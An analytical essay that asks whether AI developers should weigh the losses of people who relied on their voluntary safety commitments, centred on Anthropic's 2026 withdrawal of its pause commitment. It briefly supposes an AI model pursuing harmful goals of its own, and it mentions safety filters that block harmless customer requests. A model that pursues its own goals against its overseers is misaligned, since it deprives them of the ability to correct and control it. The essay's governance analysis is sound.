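At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made safety commitments to governments. They agreed to publish frameworks for handling severe risks and to define which risks would be intolerable (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). If they could not keep a model's risks below the intolerable level, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They added that their approaches might evolve and that they would publicly explain any changes. More companies had joined by February 2025.

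The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led a report on AI safety for the summit, welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that present extreme risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But he said governments would obviously have to regulate as well, Tech Monitor reported.

It is less clear what governments did because of these promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the British technology ministry, when asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This reply doesn't show whether the government had put off legislation because of the promises or had never planned to legislate.

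Companies had invited reliance more openly in the commitments they made to the White House starting in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. An official could reasonably have taken this to mean that a law was less urgent.

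The best evidence that governments relied on developers' safety frameworks is that some built laws around them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky's explanation of that year's revision to Anthropic's framework, pointed out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to have safety frameworks and follow them. Karnofsky, who works on Anthropic's framework, thinks companies made much of the existing legislation possible by testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards to match.

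A state law that makes a developer follow its own safety framework leaves the state exposed to changes in that framework. Suppose the framework requires outside tests before every release. If the developer deletes that requirement, the law no longer requires the tests either, although no legislator voted for the change. The state may have chosen not to write its own testing rule because the framework already contained one.

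But a legislature can protect itself better than any other group. It could put the testing requirement in the statute, or require developers to get approval before weakening their frameworks. It also has fair warning that voluntary commitments may not last. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes them as a normal stage on the way to law, as in early aviation, but notes that companies can withdraw from them whenever they want.

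Aviation regulators had decades to turn voluntary practices into rules, but Wildeford worries that AI is moving too fast for this. Some governments also have little power over a developer based abroad. Governments therefore have a good claim to advance notice of changes, though only a weak claim to have a developer weigh their losses. With six months' warning, a legislature could hold hearings or pass a temporary rule. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to give reasons for changes, which is part of what *Encino* requires of agencies, but they did not promise to give them in advance.

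### Customers

Customers most resemble the people in the agency cases, since they spend money and sign contracts, but there is little public evidence that they have relied on safety frameworks. After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, listed the ways he thought the company had used its earlier commitments, which were to dismiss critics, recruit staff, argue for voluntary measures when governments were considering harder regulation, and possibly attract investors. His list, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, does not include winning customers.

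Safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, so a retailer choosing a customer-service chatbot will care more about price and accuracy. A bank or a hospital is more likely to have relied on a framework, because its own rules may require it to check how its suppliers manage risk.

Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year more for one developer's model than for a rival's because the developer's framework requires outside security reviews. After two years the developer drops the reviews, and switching would cost the bank $300,000. That $300,000 is a reliance loss if the bank would have chosen the rival without the promise. If the bank's contract runs for another year and doesn't let it cancel, the bank also loses the extra $200,000 for that year. The $400,000 it has already paid in higher prices is not a reliance loss, because the bank got two years of a reviewed model in return.

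The bank could have protected itself with a clause that let it cancel if the developer weakened its framework. A business with ten employees usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, so its reliance deserves more protection. But it is less likely to have read the framework, and if it didn't read it, it has no reliance to protect. In principle, a customer that can show it chose the developer because of the framework has a strong claim. The developer could easily meet that claim by keeping the safeguard until current contracts end or by letting customers leave early.

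### Employees

Twelve former OpenAI employees have given the clearest account of relying on a developer's promises. In April 2025 they submitted a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Decoder reported that they had worked there between 2018 and 2024 and described control by OpenAI's nonprofit as a critical condition for their involvement. According to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), they said that executives had repeatedly emphasized this structure, that it had helped OpenAI recruit, and that many employees had joined partly because of it.

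OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same (Fortune, 2025). The promise of nonprofit control was about who runs the company, not about a particular safeguard, but it had a similar purpose because the nonprofit was supposed to oversee how the company developed AI. Although the brief took one side in a lawsuit and the former employees wrote it after leaving, it is still good evidence because they said what had mattered to them when they chose where to work.

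The evidence of what Anthropic's staff said is better than the evidence of what anyone did as a result. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy bound it to a mast, like Ulysses. He also presented a written exchange in which the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. Hubinger later replied that he had been describing what the policy said at the time and had not claimed that it would never change.

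Habryka is a critic recalling mostly private conversations, but Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, partly agreed with him. Thomas thought the Hubinger exchange was a poor example, but he conceded in remarks that Mowshowitz reprinted that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had "presented a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than the company now takes. He counted himself among the employees who had acted poorly. Habryka's general claim is probably true, since someone on the other side of the dispute conceded this much.

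The company's own documents were more cautious. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and Anthropic labeled its 2024 descriptions of future safeguards "non-binding" on its page of policy updates. Like DACA's disclaimer, this wording weakens reliance but should not automatically rule it out, particularly if a company's recruiters or senior researchers describe a policy as firmer than its text.

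A commenter on Karnofsky's post claimed that many people had relied on Anthropic's promise to pause, including in career decisions. Karnofsky guessed this was at least partly true but was surprised by "how little I've seen in the way of tangible specifics". Thomas said the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruiting people concerned about safety, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered more. Some employees probably joined because of the policy, but nobody has shown how many, or which of its promises persuaded them.

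It is also hard to say what these employees lost. Suppose a researcher turned down a university job paying $150,000 to join a developer for $400,000, and would have refused the offer if she had known that the developer would drop its pause commitment. She is far better off financially, but she spent three years helping to build a technology that she would not otherwise have worked on. Such a loss can count, since the challengers in *Regents* pointed to degrees and marriages as well as wages, but a developer would find it hard to weigh and could not give the years back. The developer could make leaving easier, for example by letting her keep shares that she would otherwise forfeit.

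Employees have some protection because they can resign. Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. But resigning does not show that someone took the job because of a safety commitment.

Employees may also have more warning than outsiders. According to Thomas, many Anthropic staff could see early discussion of a policy like the new one from January 2025, and more could see drafts for at least three months before the company published it. A candidate who accepted a job in January 2026 might have seen only the old policy, so she would have a stronger claim than a colleague who had spent a year arguing about its replacement. The senior employees who wrote the policy have the weakest claim, because it could hardly have misled them.

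### The public

Most people have never read a safety framework and did nothing differently because of one, but those who followed the subject formed expectations. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, understood Anthropic's policy to mean that if the company could not control its models, "they would stop building them". She did not say that she or anyone else had done anything because of the policy.

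Members of the public are regulatory beneficiaries, like the passengers whom airbags would have protected under Standard 208. Vester and Damon-Feng would probably exclude them, because the public invested nothing concrete and the developer granted it no right or status. Rookard's test would include nearly everyone, because a policy to prevent catastrophes is intended to benefit nearly everyone.

### The argument that the public relied collectively

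There is a more ambitious argument that the public relied on developers' commitments by not demanding regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about harder regulation comes close to it, as does Habryka's criticism of how people concerned about AI spent their time and money. As a claim about reliance, it has five premises:

1. Developers led the public to expect that they would restrain themselves.
2. Without that expectation, voters and legislators would have demanded binding rules.
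3. They held back because of the commitments.
4. It was reasonable for them to do so.
5. They are now worse off than if developers had promised nothing.

The Seoul commitments and Thomas's concession support the claim about expectations. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches, but they told governments that in an extreme case they would not build a model at all.

It is harder to know whether people would have demanded binding rules if companies had not made these commitments. Karnofsky notes that companies introduced the policies when the prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak", soon after Bengio and other prominent scientists had warned publicly of catastrophe. That timing supports the argument that people would have demanded rules. But he also thinks there has been almost no political appetite for slowing AI down immediately. Habryka disagrees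 and points to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and to calls in Congress to halt the construction of data centers. These examples show that some people wanted stricter rules, but also that the commitments did not stop everyone from demanding them.

The claim that people held back because of the commitments is the weakest. Habryka guessed that around 60 percent of the talent and funding in AI safety moved to plans built on conditional commitments, such as testing models and persuading companies to pause if a test showed danger. He thought those people should have campaigned for direct regulation. Karnofsky replied that work on such tests began before the commitments and that most people in AI safety did neither. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added that only two or three of its employees had left full-time technical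 safety jobs to join, though others in the discussion disputed her count. Habryka later conceded that he had overstated some of his ratios.

Even if his figure is right, it does not establish reliance. By his own account, many of these people chose conditional commitments because they thought policymakers were not yet convinced of the danger and would accept nothing stronger. That was a judgment about politics, and it did not require trusting the companies. Thomas says the commitments were meant to make regulation easier by showing that such rules could work. California and New York later required developers to have frameworks, so the commitments may have helped produce some laws even if they delayed others.

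Habryka also gives an example that looks more like reliance. He says people often told him the United States had to beat China in AI. When he objected that China would just steal a powerful model, they answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing such theft. However, another commenter, who had discussed this kind of security many times with funders and policy groups, had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy.

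Whether it was reasonable for a legislator to hold back depends on when they did so. In July 2023, when the first companies made their promises to the White House, nobody had much evidence of how well they would keep them. By the end of 2024, the 16 companies had publicly shown that they met an average of 53 percent of the indicators that Wang and colleagues derived from those promises. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, so a low score does not show that it broke one. But the White House had set up no way to check, and a legislator who still treated the commitments as a substitute for law in 2025 was taking a considerable risk.

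Whether the public lost by relying on developers' commitments depends on what would have happened if developers had promised nothing. Suppose a strong law had a 20 percent chance of passing in 2024 but would have had a 30 percent chance without the commitments. Reliance would then have reduced the public's chance of getting that law's protection by ten percentage points. But the public also gained whatever extra safety the commitments produced in the meantime. Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic for breaking its promises but credits its policy with modestly stronger safeguards. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, so the public might have lost or gained overall.

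A more basic objection is that most of the public only expected the developer to keep its commitments, or faced a risk if it didn't, and that neither is reliance. If a developer drops a pause commitment and releases a dangerous model, someone who had read the commitment and felt reassured is in the same danger as a neighbor who had never heard of it. The person who read it has lost nothing extra by trusting it.

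This objection defeats the argument for the public as a whole, but not for everyone in it. Choosing not to act can count as reliance under promissory estoppel. A legislator who withdrew a bill because of the Seoul commitments, and said so at the time, would have relied on them. So would a campaign group that ended a petition after a developer promised to pause, though both would need to show what they gave up.

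The rest of the public has a simpler and better claim. NHTSA had to consider airbags before it repealed Standard 208, whether or not any passenger had relied on the standard. By the same reasoning, a developer that weakens a safeguard should consider the danger to the people the safeguard protects, without requiring them to prove what Congress would have done in 2024.

### Comparing the groups

The table ranks the four groups' claims to have a developer consider their losses.

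| Group | Evidence of reliance | Main loss | Self-protection | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Documented at OpenAI; likely but less specific at Anthropic | Years of work and other jobs they turned down | Can resign, but cannot recover the time | Strong if a particular promise led them to join or stay |
| Customers | Plausible, with little public evidence | The cost of switching or rebuilding a product | Good for large customers, poor for small ones | Strong if they can show why they chose the developer |
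| Governments | Some laws build on developers' frameworks; delayed laws are only plausible | A safeguard they would have to replace by legislating | The best of the four, but slow | Weak, except for a claim to advance notice |
| The public | Almost none for most people | Greater exposure to danger | Very little | Different: a claim to have the danger considered |

The public comes last in the table only because its reliance is the hardest to show. The danger to the public could easily outweigh all the other groups' losses combined, since a pandemic would harm far more people than a canceled software contract. A developer that considered only reliance could therefore give its customers generous notice and still overlook the main reason to keep the safeguard.

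### A customer who relied on looser terms

Stricter safeguards can also hurt a developer's customers. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests. Karnofsky recounts that the filters sometimes blocked customers' harmless requests, and that the company had to decide which customers to exempt.

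Suppose a small company spent $300,000 building a tool for vaccine researchers with a model that answered detailed questions about viruses, and new filters then block a fifth of the tool's queries. It would be hard to justify counting only reliance on strict safeguards. The dealers in *Encino* had relied on a looser overtime rule, and the Supreme Court did not discount their reliance for that reason.

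The vaccine company's claim still depends on what the developer had told it. If the developer just hadn't blocked vaccine research questions yet, the company was predicting that the developer would keep allowing them, like the e-cigarette makers who expected gentle enforcement. If a salesperson had assured the company that vaccine research would remain allowed, its claim would be as strong as that of a customer who relied on outside testing.

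The results may still differ because giving customers more time before dropping a safeguard usually protects the public too, while delaying a new safeguard leaves the public exposed for longer. The developer could reasonably turn the filters on at once and then exempt laboratories whose identity and work it had checked. A duty to consider reliance should allow the developer to act in that order in an emergency. Otherwise the duty would discourage developers from tightening safeguards quickly.

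### A rival that matched a commitment

Rival developers may act on each other's commitments too. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model until it has installed protections against theft. A rival spends $50 million on the same protections and delays its model by three months, and then the first developer drops the promise.

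The rival's claim looks stronger than most customers' claims because it can show exactly what it spent, and its managers had certainly read the commitment. But it may have spent the money for other reasons, such as its own promises in Seoul or the value of the model it was protecting. It can also drop its own commitment straight away, and it knows better than almost anyone how easily a developer can change such a policy.

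Developers have even planned for their rivals to change course. Under an earlier version of its policy, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. When a company has already decided how it might respond to such a change, its $50 million loss deserves little weight, even though that is more than 500 small customers lost in total.

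How the rival responds matters more than what it loses. If the rival also removes its protections, the public faces two poorly protected models instead of one. The first developer should consider that possibility as part of the danger to the public, not as an obligation to a competitor.

A direct promise to competitors would strengthen the rival's claim. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company was "committed to doing as well or better" if all its competitors were transparently doing the right thing. A rival that adopted costly safeguards in response to such an offer would have done what Anthropic invited it to do. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should no longer use the word "committed" without qualification, because it has shown that it can back out. A rival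 that agrees would be wise to secure a fixed period of notice before Anthropic can back out, and to do so before delaying its own model.

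## Applying the test to Anthropic's 2026 removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic gave far more reasons for withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026 than Elaine Duke had given for ending DACA. The duty to consider reliance did not bind Anthropic, but anyone can judge its explanation by the questions the Supreme Court asked of DHS in *Regents*: who relied on the old policy, how much weight their reliance deserved, and whether the reasons for the change outweighed that reliance.

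### What the old policy promised

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. The policy specified which safeguards each dangerous ability required. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. These safeguards were meant to protect against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights by non-state attackers.

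If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 in place immediately, it would first try temporary measures that gave the same protection. If those failed, it would replace the model with a less capable one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also "pause training" of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was ready. Anthropic expected to need the harshest of these steps only rarely.

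By 2026 these detailed promises mattered less, because Anthropic had activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The open question was ASL-4, the next level, which Anthropic expected to need for a model that could substantially help a state's weapons program or dramatically speed up AI research. It had written little about ASL-4 except that its security should stop state-backed thieves, but it promised to specify the safeguards before training or deploying such a model. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision, has called the old pause commitment "implied". That is fair for the details of ASL-4, which did not exist yet, but the policy's opening statement covered every level.

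### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

In version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations now include security against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
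|---|---|---|
| A required safeguard is missing | Restrict the model and pause further training | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards already in use | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or stronger |
| Theft by state-backed attackers | Anthropic must guard against it at the higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower at the work of an entry-level researcher | Only the higher threshold |
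| Public reporting | Summaries when Anthropic deploys a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Notice of changes to the policy | Before they take effect | On or before the day they take effect |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

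The new risk reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic must explain in them why the benefits of its models justify the risks. A separate roadmap lists safety goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments". If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger other companies' models already pose, the report needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

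Anthropic dropped the lower threshold for automated research just as it was having trouble showing that its models were below it. On February 10, two weeks before the revision, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". A model that reached the threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own to an acceptable level. Anthropic also published a report on that kind of risk on February 10, so dropping the threshold probably saved it little immediate work, but it no longer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

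Later revisions softened the wording but did not restore the promise. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. In a later version, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations the policy does not list.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It wrote in the new policy that if a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

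In its announcement, Anthropic also admitted that its thresholds had been harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had been inconclusive. Anthropic therefore had a weak case for asking governments to act, at a time when politicians cared more about competitiveness than safety.

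Anthropic also argued that one company might be unable to meet the higher safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the strongest of its five security levels is "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to RAND's fourth level. RAND's finding about the fifth level therefore does not show that Anthropic was unable to keep its promise.

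Karnofsky addressed this gap in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he gave his own views, not the company's. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect a model from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff could either gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements did not apply soon. He also thought the old policy was distorting Anthropic's assessment of risk, since admitting a model had reached a threshold could have forced the company to stop.

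Karnofsky argued more broadly that a binding commitment is only as good as the forecast behind it. A commitment can make it harder for a developer to do the wrong thing later, but if the forecast was wrong, the developer may have to spend its effort on safeguards that do little good. He therefore saw the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws, not as a response to any recent rise in danger or decline in the prospects for regulation.

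### The charge of a broken promise

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund published their assessment through the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, but the views were their own. They disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, kept it and used an exception to avoid pausing, or dropped it openly. They preferred the third option because a promise that a company will not keep misleads people. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in use.

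Williams and Freund still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn far more attention than publishing a report that the risk is high and releasing the model anyway. They worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the revision as an excuse to weaken theirs. They also criticized Anthropic for letting people believe that the pause was binding.

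Mowshowitz went further and wrote that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises, that people relied upon". He accepted that it had technically reserved the right to change the policy. But he thought it had presented its exception as one for emergencies, and it now turned out to be willing to hold back only if others did too. In a reply to another commenter, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wrote that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word.

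Mowshowitz reported that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had promised to, so most of these critics did not want what a ban on rescission would require. They objected that Anthropic had encouraged people to trust the commitment and then treated its withdrawal as an ordinary update. A duty to consider reliance addresses that complaint more directly than it addresses the danger from an unsafe model.

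### Anthropic did not identify who had relied

Neither version 3.0 nor the announcement identifies anyone who had made plans based on the pause commitment. Anthropic came closest when it listed other companies' frameworks, and the laws that now require such frameworks, among the old policy's successes. It presented these as results it had hoped for and did not discuss what those companies or governments might lose if it withdrew its pause commitment. It also did not mention employees or customers who might have chosen Anthropic because of the commitment.

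Anthropic's old policy gave it a good idea of who might have relied on the commitment. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that the policy would inform the public of its plans and commitments, serve as a prototype for other companies and perhaps guide regulators. It added that the policy helped satisfy its promises to the White House and at the Seoul summit. Anthropic did not explain in version 3.0 or the announcement how the revision fits with its Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks, though the governments that received that promise were an obvious group to address.

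After publishing his post, Karnofsky told a commenter that he had seen few specifics about reliance. An agency could not have defended its decision with such a late remark, just as DHS could not use most of the Nielsen memorandum. The lack of specifics is also weak evidence that few people relied on the commitment, because neither of Anthropic's documents describes any attempt to ask.

### Amendment clauses and reasonable reliance

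Anyone who read the old policy knew that it could change. Under its amendment clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could propose changes, which the board could approve after consulting the Trust. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it had "always intended" the policy to be a living document. Anthropic could have gone on to argue that people should not have relied heavily on the pause commitment, but it did not, nor did it say how much weight their reliance deserved.

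The policy's history is some evidence against it. Anthropic revised the policy three times before 2026, changing how often it tested models and, in May 2025, narrowing the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. But it described the most extensive revision, in October 2024, as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A reader who followed the changes would have expected Anthropic to adjust the details but had some reason to think it would keep the central promise. Clean-energy developers trusted the IRS's five percent test for a similar reason, although the IRS had repeated it for 12 years and Anthropic's commitment lasted less than two and a half.

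The old policy also contained an exception. In the first version, as Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception became broader in October 2024. Anthropic might then lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate.

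In 2026, Anthropic relied on its general power to amend the policy rather than on this exception, and it did not claim that any rival had met the condition. Similarly, in *Asmus*, Pacific Bell ended its job-security policy without trying to show that it had met its own condition. The court allowed that. But as the dissenting chief justice argued, when a company spells out when it may abandon a promise, people reasonably expect it to keep the promise until then. That argument applies to Anthropic's commitment too.

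OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 had a similar exception with more limits. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would do so only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A customer could reasonably rely on that minimum, though not on the original safeguards, whereas Anthropic's exception set no minimum. But OpenAI could also amend its framework, and a reader who learned from Anthropic's revision would give any such exception less weight.

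People could therefore reasonably expect Anthropic to keep its pause commitment until the stated condition arose, or to give some warning before dropping it, but they could not reasonably treat it as permanent. Employees who had heard colleagues describe the commitment as firmer than its text had a better claim than outsiders who knew only the document. Karnofsky conceded that people had easily come to see the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and he wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

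### Losses, alternatives and notice

Anthropic weighed the danger of pausing alone against the danger of continuing, and many readers found its reasoning persuasive. But it left out the losses that withdrawing the commitment would cause people. It had not asked what those losses were, so it could not have known whether they were large or trivial.

Anthropic did better at considering alternatives. It said in the announcement that it could have defined ASL-4 and the level above it in a way that made compliance easy, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit. It also kept ASL-3, which avoided Duke's mistake of ending a whole program because part of it had a problem. Karnofsky considered other options, such as adding the new risk reports while keeping the pause commitment. He rejected that one because staff writing a report would still have had a reason to conclude that a model was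 below the threshold.

Anthropic gave outsiders almost no notice. It published version 3.0 on the day it took effect, although the old policy required an updated public version "before any changes take effect". If Anthropic published the text a few hours early, it technically met that requirement. The new policy allows publication on the effective date. Anthropic had also promised in the old policy to record any differences in a change log, but the entry for version 3.0 just describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. Readers had to compare the two documents to learn that the notice clause had changed.

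Anthropic could easily have given more notice. Karnofsky had been pushing for the revision for about a year, many employees could see drafts months ahead, and by Anthropic's account the situation it feared had not arisen. After a year of preparation, waiting another three months would have done little more harm, even if the old policy was already distorting the company's work, which was the main argument for speed.

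If Anthropic had been a government agency, a court would probably have accepted its reasons for the change but found its treatment of reliance inadequate. Anthropic considered alternatives more fully than Duke did, but it gave no more consideration than she did to the people who had relied on the policy.

### California's duty to publish a justification

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, comes closest to legally requiring an explanation for such a change. A large developer that materially changes the framework the law requires must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

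This duty probably did not apply to the removal of the pause commitment. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it uses "separate compliance frameworks" where laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk by specific thresholds. In the announcement, it listed its Frontier Compliance Framework among the documents that address these laws, and Williams and Freund also describe that framework as separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy. California could argue that the policy is a framework under SB 53 too, since the law defines the term broadly as a developer's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

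Keeping two documents benefits the state, because Anthropic cannot change its legal obligations by rewriting its voluntary policy. But it also lets a developer put its most ambitious promises in the voluntary document and withdraw them without justifying the withdrawal to anyone.

Anthropic would probably have satisfied SB 53 anyway, since it published its reasons the same day. The law requires a justification but does not mention reliance. A developer can comply by arguing that a change is good for safety or necessary to compete, without naming anyone the change would hurt. Since the developer has 30 days after the change to publish, people may learn of it only when it is too late to object or make other plans.

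### What a reliance statement could have contained

The following notice is an illustration. Anthropic published nothing like it, and the survey results, dates and transition measures are fictional.

> **Proposed change to the Responsible Scaling Policy.** Anthropic plans to withdraw its commitment to pause training or deployment when it cannot put required safeguards in place. The commitment will remain in force until May 25, 2026, 90 days after this notice, and Anthropic will keep all its current safeguards. Anthropic asked its employees and its 100 largest customers what they had done because of the commitment. Of the 900 employees who replied, 70 said they would have refused the job without it. Four customers had chosen Anthropic partly because of it, and estimate that switching suppliers would cost them $3 million in total. Two legislators' offices said they had left a similar requirement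 out of a bill. The policy allowed Anthropic to amend it, so nobody could count on the commitment lasting forever. But Anthropic repeated it in earlier revisions, and some staff described it to job candidates as firmer than it was. Anthropic gives the most weight to employees who joined recently, before they could see drafts of this change. It considered keeping the commitment until a rival released a dangerous model, but decided against this because the commitment already discourages candid testing. Employees who joined because of the commitment may resign by the end of 2026 and keep shares that would have vested over the following year. Customers who chose Anthropic because of it may cancel their contracts without penalty. These measures will not give employees back the years they have worked at Anthropic or replace laws that legislatures decided not to pass. Anthropic believes that pausing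 alone while less careful developers continued would be more dangerous than accepting these losses. It will publish a response to comments before the change takes effect.

The fictional notice ends with the same decision Anthropic made, but it would still have helped people whose losses depended on timing, and it would have produced the specifics Karnofsky said he had not seen. A legislature could have used the 90 days to hold a hearing, and governments could have asked about the Seoul promise.

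A rough calculation suggests that the notice period would have delayed Anthropic's work very little. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that a model would reach a higher threshold within two years, spread evenly over that time. The chance of it happening during the 90 days would be about 6 percent. If it did, and Anthropic lacked the required safeguards, the old commitment would have held up its work for 45 days on average, which makes the expected delay about three days. A developer much closer to a threshold would face a longer expected delay and might reasonably choose a shorter notice period.

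### Would developers promise less?

The main objection to a duty like this is that developers would respond by making weaker promises. Karnofsky's account is good evidence that this could happen, because he helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had thought about future revisions the way his critics do.

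Less ambitious policies could make AI less safe. Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to develop better filters against questions about biological weapons, and Karnofsky thinks the company would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a very similar policy. If Anthropic had published only vague goals in 2023, its safeguards might have been worse in 2025. But Karnofsky also thinks a policy can push a company to act even if its commitments are not ironclad, because falling short would be embarrassing.

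Karnofsky objects to the presumption that loosening a commitment is dishonorable. He wants people to judge each change on its merits, and he thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons. A duty to consider reliance is compatible with this view because it requires an explanation but does not presume that the change is wrong. Under such a duty, the merits would include the losses of people who trusted the policy.

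A duty to explain would also deter commitments much less than a duty to keep them. Suppose a developer sees a 30 percent chance that it will later want to drop a pause commitment. If explaining the change would require a survey, a notice and transition measures costing $2 million, the duty adds $600,000 to the expected cost of making the promise. If the developer had to keep the promise and a pause would cost $2 billion, the expected cost would be $600 million. A company that refuses to make a promise because of the smaller cost probably did not value it highly, and people are better off not planning around such a promise.

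The developer's lawyers might worry more about what the company would admit in an honest statement. If a company announces that 70 employees joined because of its commitment, and that it should have expected this, it gives them evidence for two elements of a promissory estoppel claim. A cautious company would write as little as possible, or claim that nobody relied on the commitment. A legislature could reduce this problem by barring courts from using the statement as evidence of liability, as federal rules already do for repairs a company makes after an accident. Employees and customers could still sue using their own records.

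The duty might also keep a bad policy in place longer. If Karnofsky is right that the pause commitment discouraged candid testing, every month of delay harmed safety as well as Anthropic's business. A ninety-day delay may be acceptable, but years of litigation like those that followed the DACA rescission would not be. This is a strong reason not to copy the remedy courts use against agencies. A court that set aside version 3.0 for ignoring reliance would have restored the pause commitment, and might have forced Anthropic to stop training a model because its explanation was incomplete. A fine for failing to publish a proper justification, like the penalties in SB 53, would leave the new policy in force while still giving the company a reason to find out who had relied on the old one.
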